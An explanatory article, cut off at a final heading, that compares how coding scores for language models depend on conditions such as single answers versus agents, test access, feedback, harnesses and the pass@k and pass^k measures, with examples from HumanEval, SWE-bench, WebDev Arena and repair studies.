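# Comparing code written by language models: single answers, runnable environments, test access and repeated attempts

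## What does "one-shot" mean, and what conditions lie behind a coding score?

To compare how well large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write code, people give several models the same programming tasks and count how many of the resulting programs work. That count depends on the testing conditions as well as on the model. Suppose two people send models A and B the same request for a program that merges a folder of spreadsheets. The first person uses a chat window for each model, then copies out the code and runs it. A's program works, but B's stops with an error because one file has an empty column. The second person also uses a chat window for A, but opens B in a coding tool that can run programs on a copy of the folder. B's first draft hits the same error, so B reads the error message and fixes the code. The final version works and also handles a misspelt heading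 in another file, which A's program skips without warning. The first person says A is better at "one-shot" coding, and the second says B is. They disagree because B could run its code in the second trial and A could not.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

In language model research, "one-shot" first referred to the number of examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used it for a prompt with a task description and one worked demonstration. "Zero-shot" meant a description alone, and "few-shot" typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations doesn't determine how many answers the model may give or whether it can run anything.

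"One shot" can also mean that the model writes its code in a single response and cannot run or revise it. Papers also call this single-pass, single-turn or single-shot. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for a specialised language that the software company Salesforce uses to build chatbots, mixes the two senses in one sentence. Its plainest setting is "one shot with no tools", meaning one answer, and this setting has a "zero-shot" version with no examples and a "two-shot" version with two.

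In the newest usage, "one-shot" means one request followed by a long stretch of independent work. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had models build machine-learning programs under two basic arrangements. In "Oneshot", the model had up to six hours to explore the data and to write, run and debug its code. The arrangement closer to a single answer was called "Chat". People also use the term this way informally. In *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, the programmer Scott Hanselman (2026) describes people impressed by a "one shot of Minecraft", a whole game from one request. He objects that the word "Minecraft" already specifies most of the game, and that no single word could do this for a new program. A forum commenter, LoganDark, praises one-shot prompting as a test of independence, citing a model that worked for more than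 eight hours on one instruction.

An agent is a model that runs commands, reads the results and revises its work before submitting it. "Single answer" and "agent" are safer terms than "one-shot", since a score labelled "one-shot" could come from either.

### From prompt to score

Both are graded in the same basic way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern with HumanEval, a collection of 164 hand-written Python problems. In one problem, the prompt contains the first line of a function and a short description: given a list of whole numbers, return the sum of the odd ones in even positions. Three examples follow, including that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The model writes the body of the function. The evaluators' software runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage,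 and compares its output on various inputs with the correct output. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 such tests per problem. A problem counts as solved if the function passes all its tests, and the model's score is the share of problems solved.

The score depends on hidden tests, which the model cannot read. The examples in the prompt are visible, and a careful model (or one that can run code) will check its function against them. This catches some mistakes. For example, a function that adds up every number in an even position, instead of only the odd ones, gets the first two examples right and the third wrong.

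Chen and colleagues ran the code because comparing its text with a reference solution worked badly. Wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. But running code reveals only the errors that the tests cover, and HumanEval's tests missed some wrong functions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that a later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem to catch them.

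Tests can also err in the other direction, as SWE-bench shows. This benchmark consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code, and must edit the code. The evaluators then run two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the edit broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

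SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. In one case, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other tasks, because OpenAI deliberately chose ones that a strong model kept failing. But the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark.

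Scores also depend on the all-or-nothing rule, which counts a task as solved only if the code passes every hidden test. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran an agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one task. Five tasks are too few to rate the agent, but they show that the same work can score 80% by tests passed and 20% by tasks solved.

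### The conditions that can differ

Between the prompt and the grading, evaluators make choices that a bare score does not reveal.

- Runnable environment: the model may or may not have an isolated machine, usually a container, in which it can execute code before handing it in.
- Test access: some or all of the tests may be visible, so that the model can read or run them while it works, or all of them may be hidden.
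- Feedback: after an attempt the model may learn nothing, or it may receive an error message, a pass or fail verdict, the names of the failed tests, or their full details.
- Number of attempts: the model may have one try or many, and if many, somebody or something has to choose which one counts.
- Harness: this is the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and decides when to stop, and with different harnesses GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on one version of SWE-bench.
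- Budget: evaluators may cap the steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or money for each task.
- Internet access: a connected model can look up documentation, and sometimes the published solution.

These conditions vary more independently than the labels suggest. In the "Chat" arrangement that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, the model could not run anything, but it still got feedback because the harness ran its script and sent back the error message if the script crashed. The agent in the five-task trial by Jiang and colleagues could edit files but had no permission to run commands, so it worked step by step without being able to test its code. Conditions not listed here, such as the amount of memory, also affect scores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found SWE-bench scores 1.54 percentage points higher when it gave the test machines five times as much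 memory.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the odd-numbers problem above, a single answer from one of the 2021 Codex models had a 17% chance of passing. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. If n is the number of complete attempts at a task and c the number that succeed, three measures follow:

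- pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, with the estimate c / n
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the estimate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with the estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Both of the longer formulas count the groups of k that can be drawn from the n attempts. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average of the formulas' results over its tasks. The estimator for pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, added pass^k.

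Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a study of engineering code, give a handy example: three successes in five attempts. Pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%. Five attempts contain ten different groups of three. No group consists only of failures, because there were only two failures, so pass@3 is 100%. Exactly one group consists only of successes, so pass^3 is 1/10, or 10%. With five attempts these are all the values that a task can take:

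| Successes in five attempts | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cubing the success rate is simpler than counting, but on average it overestimates pass^3. For a success rate of 0.6, it gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Cubing is equivalent to drawing three attempts and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same success can count three times. The matching shortcut for pass@k underestimates on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, includes the cubing version among its formulas. The error is smaller with 20 attempts per task, as in that benchmark: 12 successes give 19.3% by counting and 21.6% by cubing.

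A benchmark's average pass@1 does not determine its pass@3 or pass^3. A model that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four scores 60% on all three measures. A model that solves every task in three of five attempts also has a pass@1 of 60%, but its pass@3 is 100% and its pass^3 is 10%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives about 42% as the chance of three successes in a row at a 75% success rate, which is right for a single task but can be badly off for a whole benchmark. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been solving some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

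All of these formulas assume that the attempts are independent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this requires a reset between attempts, so that nothing an earlier attempt leaves behind can affect a later one. The formulas also require n to count complete attempts, and Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of unit tests instead. If tests are counted as attempts, a submission that passes four of its ten tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6% without solving the task. Their larger figures for the inflation come from synthetic data, so it remains unclear how common the mistake is in real benchmarks. The meaning of k can also change. In *AgentScript-Eval*, k counts runs of one finished chatbot, whose replies vary from run to run. The paper reports pass@3 in this sense for single answers and pass@1 for agents, so single answers get three chances and agents get one.

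### Which measure fits which use

Pass@k is the right measure when generating many answers is inexpensive and there is a dependable way to check them, such as an existing thorough test suite. Without such a check, it can greatly overstate a model's performance. The strongest Codex model of 2021 solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per problem. With 100 answers, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but identifying it required the hidden tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points rather than 40. For one smaller model, a low temperature (little randomness in the choice of words) gave the best pass@1 and a high temperature gave the best pass@100, so a model tuned for one measure starts at a disadvantage on the other.

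For ordinary work with a coding agent, pass@1 is closer to what matters. Jiang and colleagues observe that engineers run an agent once and need it to work, rather than running it fifty times and keeping the best result. However, the "reliability@k" they propose in response keeps the pass@k formula, so one success in k attempts still earns full marks.

Pass^k suits jobs that recur without anyone checking each result, such as an agent that updates a project's dependencies every night. It also suits work in which mistakes are hard to see. Hamdi and colleagues chose it because an engineering program can run without errors and still print plausible but wrong numbers. A user who cannot tell which program is correct gains little from knowing that one of three is.

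## What can a single answer without execution tell us?

The main argument for single-answer tests is that they are simple, which makes them cheap to run. The Aider Polyglot leaderboard comes close to a single-answer test because each model gets one attempt at each of 225 programming exercises and one retry after it sees the test results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, reports that a full run cost $29.08 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and $1.30 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, or about 13 cents and 0.6 cents per exercise. An agent, by contrast, may work on one task for hours.

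A single answer takes little compute, so it is practical to collect many. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 32,800 for one model. Repeated answers are also easier to keep independent than repeated agent runs, because an answer leaves behind no files or installed packages that could affect the next one.

The harness has less influence too, because a single answer involves no tools, loop or stopping rule. But software still has to extract the code from the response, and how it does this can affect the result. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that several models wrote HumanEval functions with correct logic but stray Unicode characters that made Python reject the code. The evaluators removed these characters before running the tests, which kept working logic from being counted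 as failure.

Finally, a model without tools cannot search the web or a project's files for the solution, so it can only recall one from memory. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their models had trained on public code, and more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. That protection weakened once they published the problems and tests. As *Vibe Coding* notes, OpenAI has since found that every frontier model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Removing tools does not stop a model from recalling memorised answers, but using new problems helps. LiveCodeBench keeps adding competition problems marked with their release dates, so evaluators can pick ones newer than a model's training data.

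### From HumanEval to saturation

HumanEval separated models well at first. With one answer per problem, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, the open model GPT-J solved 11.4%, and OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8%. The problems also varied widely in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, but only a 0.5% chance of writing one that decodes a string whose letters have been rotated in groups of three.

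Frontier models now score 95% or more on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of 974 short tasks that Google researchers published in 2021. *Vibe Coding* attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight problems, so a ranking of the best models depends on a handful of tasks, some of them faulty. HumanEval is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish these models.

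Stricter grading can delay saturation. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, whose extra tests cut pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. The larger drop for 100 attempts is expected, because more attempts give a model more chances to pass weak tests with a wrong function.

SvelteBench shows how quickly models can reach top scores even on a specialised test. Svelte is a framework for building web interfaces, and version 5 introduced a syntax called runes. In *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, Stanislav Khromov (2025) explains that he built the benchmark because most models struggled with this syntax, which was rare in their training data. Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench* describes a method that follows HumanEval's, in which a model receives a written description of a component, such as a counter with two buttons, and automated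 tests check the component it writes.

*Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench* (2025), a developer's post, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on all nine components, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@1 of 40% on a component called "inspect". This is the only gap the post reports between the two models, and it may be due more to the test than to the models, because the benchmark carries a warning that the "inspect" test has known correctness problems.

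SvelteBench 2.0 is no longer a single-answer test. In the results that Svelte (2026) published in January, the prompt includes the tests, and the model can run them and check its syntax before submitting. In one report, GLM-4.7-FlashX, an inexpensive model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sent its draft of the counter to the syntax checker, replaced the outdated click commands that the checker flagged, ran the four tests and submitted code that passed them all. But it submitted its first draft of a list of *Seinfeld* characters without checking it. That draft had a syntax error on its second line and failed both tests. Running the tests would have exposed the error, so the failure came from not using the tools as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge of Svelte.

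Some single-answer tests still leave models room to improve. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many different software libraries, frontier models score around 60%, against 97% for humans. Regularly adding new problems to a benchmark, however, does not guarantee a useful spread of scores. LiveCodeBench constantly adds problems, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found its top models only 3.9 points apart and counts it as a case of score compression.

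When a test is saturated and no longer separates models by score, their answers may still differ in informative ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts of correctly solved items to predict how models would do on harder tasks, and found that the transcripts contained information missing from the scores. That information seems to be spread through the response, since the predictions kept some of their value when the researchers deleted any one third of the text.

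Saturated tests are still useful for other purposes. HumanEval can still separate smaller models, and researchers use it when they want to hold the task constant. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared six ways of organising code generation, using two models and 1,968 solutions in total. It used HumanEval because the problem descriptions, grading and execution environment are fixed. The study was about the complexity of the code, so it didn't need problems that the models would fail.

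### Testing the model or testing the product

The main objection to single-answer tests is that people don't program this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that real programming often involves trying several approaches and repeatedly fixing bugs. They approximated this process by generating many answers and keeping one that passes. The approximation is rough because the model generates each answer without feedback on earlier failures.

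Single-answer results can also go out of date when people change how they use models. The review *Vibe Coding* cites a study by El Haji and colleagues, who had models from around 2024 write unit tests in one response. The pass rate was 45.3% when the project already had tests for the model to imitate, and 7.5% when it had none. The review describes this finding as largely obsolete because current tools run the tests they generate, read the error messages and revise until the code compiles. A compilation failure now adds computing time instead of ending the attempt. However, the review also reports that tests written by models still catch fewer bugs than tests written by people.

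People do rely on single answers, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, where a tool suggests one completion as the programmer types and has no tests to check it with. People who copy code from a chat window are in much the same position.

An evaluator may want to measure the model separately from the product around it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, makes a related point about a SWE-bench leaderboard that runs every model in the same small agent. Using one prompt for all of them makes the comparison fair but leaves the quality of each company's own harness unmeasured. Single-answer tests go further and remove the agent too, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a model has learned about a programming language, or who plans to build a harness and needs a shortlist of models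 to try in it.

The shortlist is useful only if skill at single answers carries over to agent work, and it may not. Eric Hexter tested this on a small scale in Los Techies' *Single-Shot Lies*. He first gave single-answer tests to models that run on a local machine, such as writing a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. Google's gemma4 scored 10 out of 10 on every test, and again when he repeated them. He then asked six models, including the top performers on those tests, to write a C# program of roughly 150 lines in aider, a harness that applies a model's edits to files. The program had to read names and scores from a file and print the top three.

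Only one model, devstral, produced a working program, in five rounds and 147 seconds. Gemma4 reached the ten-minute limit without producing any useful code. It described the program or wrote code as if in a chat, while aider required edits in a fixed format. Qwen3-coder produced edits, but aider could not read them. Hexter thinks its code was probably fine and calls this a compatibility problem. In a preview of the next instalment, he says one configuration change took a model from 0 to 100 points, and qwen3-coder was the only model with 0.

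The experiment covers one task with one reported result per model, and its scoring is crude, since gemma4 earned 20 points out of 100 for producing nothing useful while qwen3-coder got none for code in the wrong format. Hexter also notes that one success in six matches a 17% pass rate from the research literature and says that this is not luck. But with six models, the only possible rates near that figure are 0%, 17% and 33%, so the match is weak evidence. The experiment does show that a model with a perfect single-answer record can fail completely in an agent loop. Controlled studies with many tasks are needed to measure how often the order of models changes between the two settings.

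### Drawings from one prompt

Many people compare models informally by giving each the same short request and looking at the results. The best-known example is Willison's *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), which gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as text, as instructions for drawing shapes at given positions. The model therefore has to place a beak, two wheels and a pair of legs by writing code, without seeing the result. Willison chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file was in the training data yet.

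The test is easy to repeat, and anyone can judge the drawings at a glance. But it has no pass mark, and with only one drawing per model, the result depends a lot on chance. The test is also famous, and AI companies have used it to market new models, which gives them a reason to prepare for it. A wider set of prompts reduces this problem. In *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (2025), Willison describes how Tom Gally ran 30 similar prompts on nine models, including "an octopus operating a pipe organ". When the prompt asked for a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview drew the best engine, while DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a brown capsule hanging in the air, with barely a chimney.

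Robert Glaser changed the conditions instead of the subject. In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (2025), he gave models Willison's prompt with instructions to convert the drawing to an image, look at it, improve the code and continue until satisfied. The models had a command line and could view images, and they all used the same browser tool for the conversion, so that differences in rendering software would not affect the comparison. Glaser deliberately gave no advice on what to improve. He ran eight configurations once each:

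| Model and reasoning setting | Rounds | What changed between the first and last drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | A chain from the pedals to the rear wheel, better proportions, arms that hold the handlebars |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | A new pose for the pelican and a new position for the bicycle |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Cleaner curves, spokes and arms in the same composition |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | Proper legs and feet, otherwise small adjustments |
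| GPT-5, medium | 5 | Better proportions and clearer shapes in the same composition |
| GPT-5.1, high | 3 | More spokes, clouds and a smile, with an attempt to move the legs and pedals |
| GPT-5.1, low | 3 | A glow around the sun, while the bicycle stayed broken |
| GPT-5-Codex, medium | 5 | More layers on an already confused drawing |

Opus 4.1 improved its drawing most clearly, because its changes made the bicycle more mechanically plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to rearrange the picture. Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 refined their original drawings, and the GPT-5.1 runs mostly added decoration. GPT-5-Codex made an already overcomplicated drawing more complex. Glaser concluded that revising one's own picture is a different skill from drawing a good one on the first attempt.

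In a follow-up post, he called Gemini 3 Pro the clear winner after it produced ten versions. According to Gemini's log, not every version was an improvement. The model added motion lines in version 6, got some of them wrong, and corrected them only in version 10. Version 7 was supposed to add a helmet, but the model left it out of the code.

These results are suggestive at most. Glaser ran each configuration only once, so good revisions could be due to luck, and he judged the drawings himself. Comparing first and last drawings also doesn't exactly compare Willison's test with an agent version, because Glaser's models knew from the prompt that they could revise, which may have affected their first drafts.

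### Votes on web pages and games

WebDev Arena turned the informal one-prompt test into a ranking. Arena, a website for comparing models that was also known as LMArena, launched it in December 2024. A user typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each wrote a web app, and the user tried both apps and voted for the better one. Arena then estimated a strength for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that works from wins and losses. On the scale commonly used for chess ratings, the estimated chance that model A beats model B is

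1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

Many of the votes concerned the same few requests, because users clicked on the sample prompts on the start page. When Arena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the order of the models barely changed, which suggests that the samples had not distorted it much. The subject of the request mattered more. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked near the bottom for games but much higher in other categories, so its overall rank depended on what people happened to ask for. Another 11.6% of requests were for clones of existing sites or apps. Hanselman's objection to the one-prompt Minecraft applies to these too, since the name of a famous product supplies most of the specification.

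In WebDev Arena, each model wrote a complete app in a single file without being able to test it, and the site then ran the app on an isolated machine. In 18% of votes, users marked both apps as bad, often because of missing software packages, code that did not compile or faults in how the app tracked its data. A model able to build its app would have seen many of these errors before users did.

Although WebDev Arena has no agent loop, the software around the model still affected scores enough to move models up or down the leaderboard. Arena required each model to fit its answer into a fixed structure, with separate fields for the plan, the required packages and the code, which made the answers easier to process. Every model Arena tested scored higher without this requirement, by between 13 and 89 points, and Gemini models gained the most. On the chess rating scale, an 89-point gain turns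 an even match into one that the model wins about 62% of the time.

Arena replaced the system with Code Arena in November 2025. In its launch announcement, Arena argued that evaluations should reflect the iterative way software is built. Models now work in several steps, using tools to create, read and edit files and run commands. Users can watch the app being built, and Arena records every action. Users still compare two apps and vote, but they now judge function, ease of use and faithfulness to the request as well as design. The apps were still fairly small at launch, and Arena listed React projects with several files as a coming feature.

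Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, has made the same move. It has models build whole web applications and grades these with tests. The top six models in its current results all worked through OpenHands, an agent harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%, and no model consistently passes every test, so this benchmark still leaves room to rank models, unlike HumanEval.

Arena did not carry the old votes over to Code Arena, explaining that the two sets of votes came from different scoring systems, environments and assumptions, and that combining them would compromise the data. InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* reported that the old data had not "yet" been merged, but Arena's reasons would also apply to a later merger. A model's win with an app it could not run while writing is not evidence of how the same model performs when it can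 run commands.

The published leaders of the two boards do not overlap, so we cannot use them to tell whether the order of models changed. On the old board, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first with an average win rate of 76%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. By June 19, 2026, Code Arena had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models, according to Arena (2026). None of the old top three was among the eight models it listed as the best for their price, which ranged from Claude Fable 5 at 1654 points to IBM's granite-4.1-8b at 1201. Even if the same models had appeared on both boards, a change in their order would have been hard to interpret, because Arena changed the tools, the voting criteria and the interface at once.

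## What does a model gain from running its code and trying again?

A model that can run its code finds some of its mistakes before submitting it. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and revises the program, repeating this until the program works or the budget runs out. In an agent, the model starts each run itself, while in simpler set-ups the harness runs the code and sends the result to the model.

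*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) follows OpenAI's o4-mini through three attempts at a LeetCode problem. The task is to make all the numbers in a list equal at the lowest total cost. The only moves are adding 1 to one number and adding 1 to two different numbers at once, and each has its own cost. The model's first program tried a few candidate values for the final number and kept the one with the lowest cost. It failed on the list 55, 52, 29, 11, where a single addition cost 18 and a double addition cost 2. The model then received the list, its program's answer (122) and the correct answer (118). The program's answer was the cost of raising every number to 63, but raising them only to 62 costs less. The second program tried more candidates and solved this case, but on another list it answered 144 instead of 90. The third tried even more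 and passed every test.

This program ran and gave a wrong result. Others crash partway, run too slowly or fail to compile, meaning that the compiler cannot translate their source code into something the machine can run. Some errors are much easier to detect than others. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives two C++ examples. In one, a stored value and a function in the same class share a name, so the program does not compile. In the other, a program that cleans up phone numbers accepts one whose exchange, the three digits after the area code, begins with 1, which the task forbids. Trying to compile the first program exposes its error. The second program runs normally, and its error appears only if someone tries such a number and knows that the program should reject it.

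### Which errors a model can repair

Zhang and Kothari measured how often models repaired each type of error. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 450 LeetCode problems and kept the 32 that the models failed most often. Each model then had up to ten rounds per problem in Python, and again in Java. After each failure, it received its earlier attempts and a message about the latest one.

| Failure | What the model received | Failures | Fixed on the next attempt |
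|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile (Java only) | The compiler's message | 17 | 15 (88%) |
| Crashed, Python | The error message | 29 | 24 (83%) |
| Crashed, Java | The error message | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | The failing input, the correct output and the program's output | 1,184 | 407 (34%) |
| Too slow | A request for a faster algorithm | 230 | 46 (20%) |

The models were best at repairing compilation errors and Python crashes. They repaired Java crashes less often, but one model, GPT-4.1-mini, caused 10 of the 17 and fixed none. The errors they repaired most easily were also rare, since about 95% of all failures were wrong answers or slow programs.

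The table exaggerates the contrast, however, because Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more tests than the last. After a program that does not compile, the next attempt needs to pass only one test. After a program that passes 98% of the tests, it has to pass some of the remaining 2%. Still, the order of the rows makes sense, because a compiler usually reports the line and the rule that the code breaks, while after a wrong answer the model has to find the mistake itself.

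A message that a program is too slow gives the model even less information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten Java programs for a problem called "Longest Special Path II", and all ten were too slow. Nine of them passed 99.56% of the tests, and the other passed 99.85%. The first program used a loop to undo earlier steps one at a time. The sixth stored the steps in a list but still looped over them. The model needed a different algorithm, and the feedback didn't identify the slow part of the program.

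The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept solving more problems as the rounds went on, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped improving after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems with a single answer, but in a calibration run it solved 68.8% of its problems within ten rounds. Feedback does not account for all of that gain. Zhang and Kothari chose the 32 problems because models had failed them, so a second set of single answers would probably have scored above zero. They also raised the randomness of the model's output for the loop and picked the settings that worked best. Ten fresh attempts without feedback would also have solved some problems.

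*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) tested repair with much more exact feedback. Claude models wrote JavaScript programs describing the behaviour of a real software system. Each model then had one chance to repair its program after seeing every step it got wrong, including the state before the step, the real system's result and the program's result. The large models Opus and Fable used this feedback well, but the small model Haiku did not. Sonnet, in between, repaired everything in only one of the experiment's two runs. Because each model had one repair attempt per run, only the difference between the strongest and weakest models is reliable.

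### How much the score rises

The largest gains are in ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software. Models know it poorly, and little ABAP code is public. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 164 HumanEval problems adapted to ABAP and 16 tasks involving business databases, running each task ten times. After a failure, the model received the SAP system's error message or the unit test results, for up to five rounds.

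| Model | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.28% | 41.83% | 58.67% | 77.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.11% | 41.50% | 52.78% | 74.67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.44% | 13.61% | 26.33% | 46.17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.11% | 12.94% | 20.06% | 29.33% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.72% | 16.22% | 17.89% | 20.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.67% | 20.83% |
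| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.00% | 8.50% | 10.06% | 13.00% |
| Codestral-22B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

GPT-5 tripled its score in two rounds. (One passage of the paper gives GPT-5's two-round score as 52.78%, but that is Claude Sonnet 4's figure.) Llama 3.3 produced no working programs in its first two attempts but later reached 20.83%. Codestral stayed at zero because it mixed explanations with its code and the software could not reliably extract the program, a problem unrelated to ABAP.

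These gains are so large because the models mainly lacked knowledge of ABAP, and the compiler's messages supplied it. Leading models already solve nearly all HumanEval problems in Python, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were probably capable of solving them. About 85% of GPT-5's failed attempts had ABAP syntax errors, and the other 15% failed the unit tests. The 15% understates how common logic errors were, because a program with a syntax error never reaches the tests.

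The gains shrink in later rounds partly because fewer failures remain and partly because those failures are harder to repair. GPT-5 fixed about 28% of its remaining failures in the first round and 29% in the second, but only 11% in the fifth. Wallraven and colleagues also found that, after five rounds, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved most tasks in either more than 90% of runs or fewer than 10%. A few tasks accounted for much of the remaining failure, and more rounds of the same feedback might not have helped with them.

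Models gain less in better-known languages. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four smaller open models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Two rounds of feedback raised pass@1 by an average of five percentage points, mostly because compilation failures fell by four points. Rust gained the most, with compilation failures falling by eight points and pass@1 rising by six. Its compiler enforces strict rules about memory use, and models had seen less Rust in training.

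Some of the repaired Rust programs ran for the first time but gave wrong answers, which raised the share of tests with wrong output by three points. In Python, where almost nothing fails to compile, the smaller gain of four points came with fewer timeouts and crashes.

Limited feedback on wrong answers may also have reduced the gains in *PROBE*. The model received the error message after a compilation error or a crash, but after a wrong answer it learned only that its program had failed the unit tests, without seeing the failing case. Zhang and Kothari provided the failing case and the correct output, and their models still fixed only about a third of wrong answers. Errors of logic can therefore be hard to fix even with detailed feedback, although the two studies' problems and models differ too much to show how much the detail helps.

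Nogueira and colleagues also tried a one-shot prompt, meaning one that includes a worked example of input and output. The example left average pass@1 almost unchanged, while a chance to revise added five points. They attribute the example's small effect to the basic prompt, which already described the input and output formats in detail.

A third study suggests that much of the benefit comes from the first round. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, built a system that translates C programs into Rust. They tested it on 50 files, 30 of them internal code for car electronics that models were unlikely to have seen. The system compiles each translation and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. It then fuzzes the C and Rust versions, which means it feeds them many generated inputs and compares their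 output. It sends errors and differences back to the model.

For GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per file, the chance that at least one of five translations passed all the checks (pass@5) was 0.69 with one call per run, 0.78 with two and 0.79 with five. The chance that at least one compiled was 0.88 with one call, 0.98 with two and 1.00 with five. Long files were the main difficulty, as files of up to 500 tokens almost always succeeded and most of those above 1,000 failed.

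The first round of feedback also brought most of the gain for the reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, which started from higher scores. Feedback narrowed the differences between models. Without it, GPT-4o mini's pass@1 was about 50% higher than that of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, but with it the difference fell to 13%.

In all four of these studies, the models revised their code using feedback from the same checks that determined their scores. This is more help than a programmer gets when nobody has written the tests yet.

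### Errors that a run does not expose

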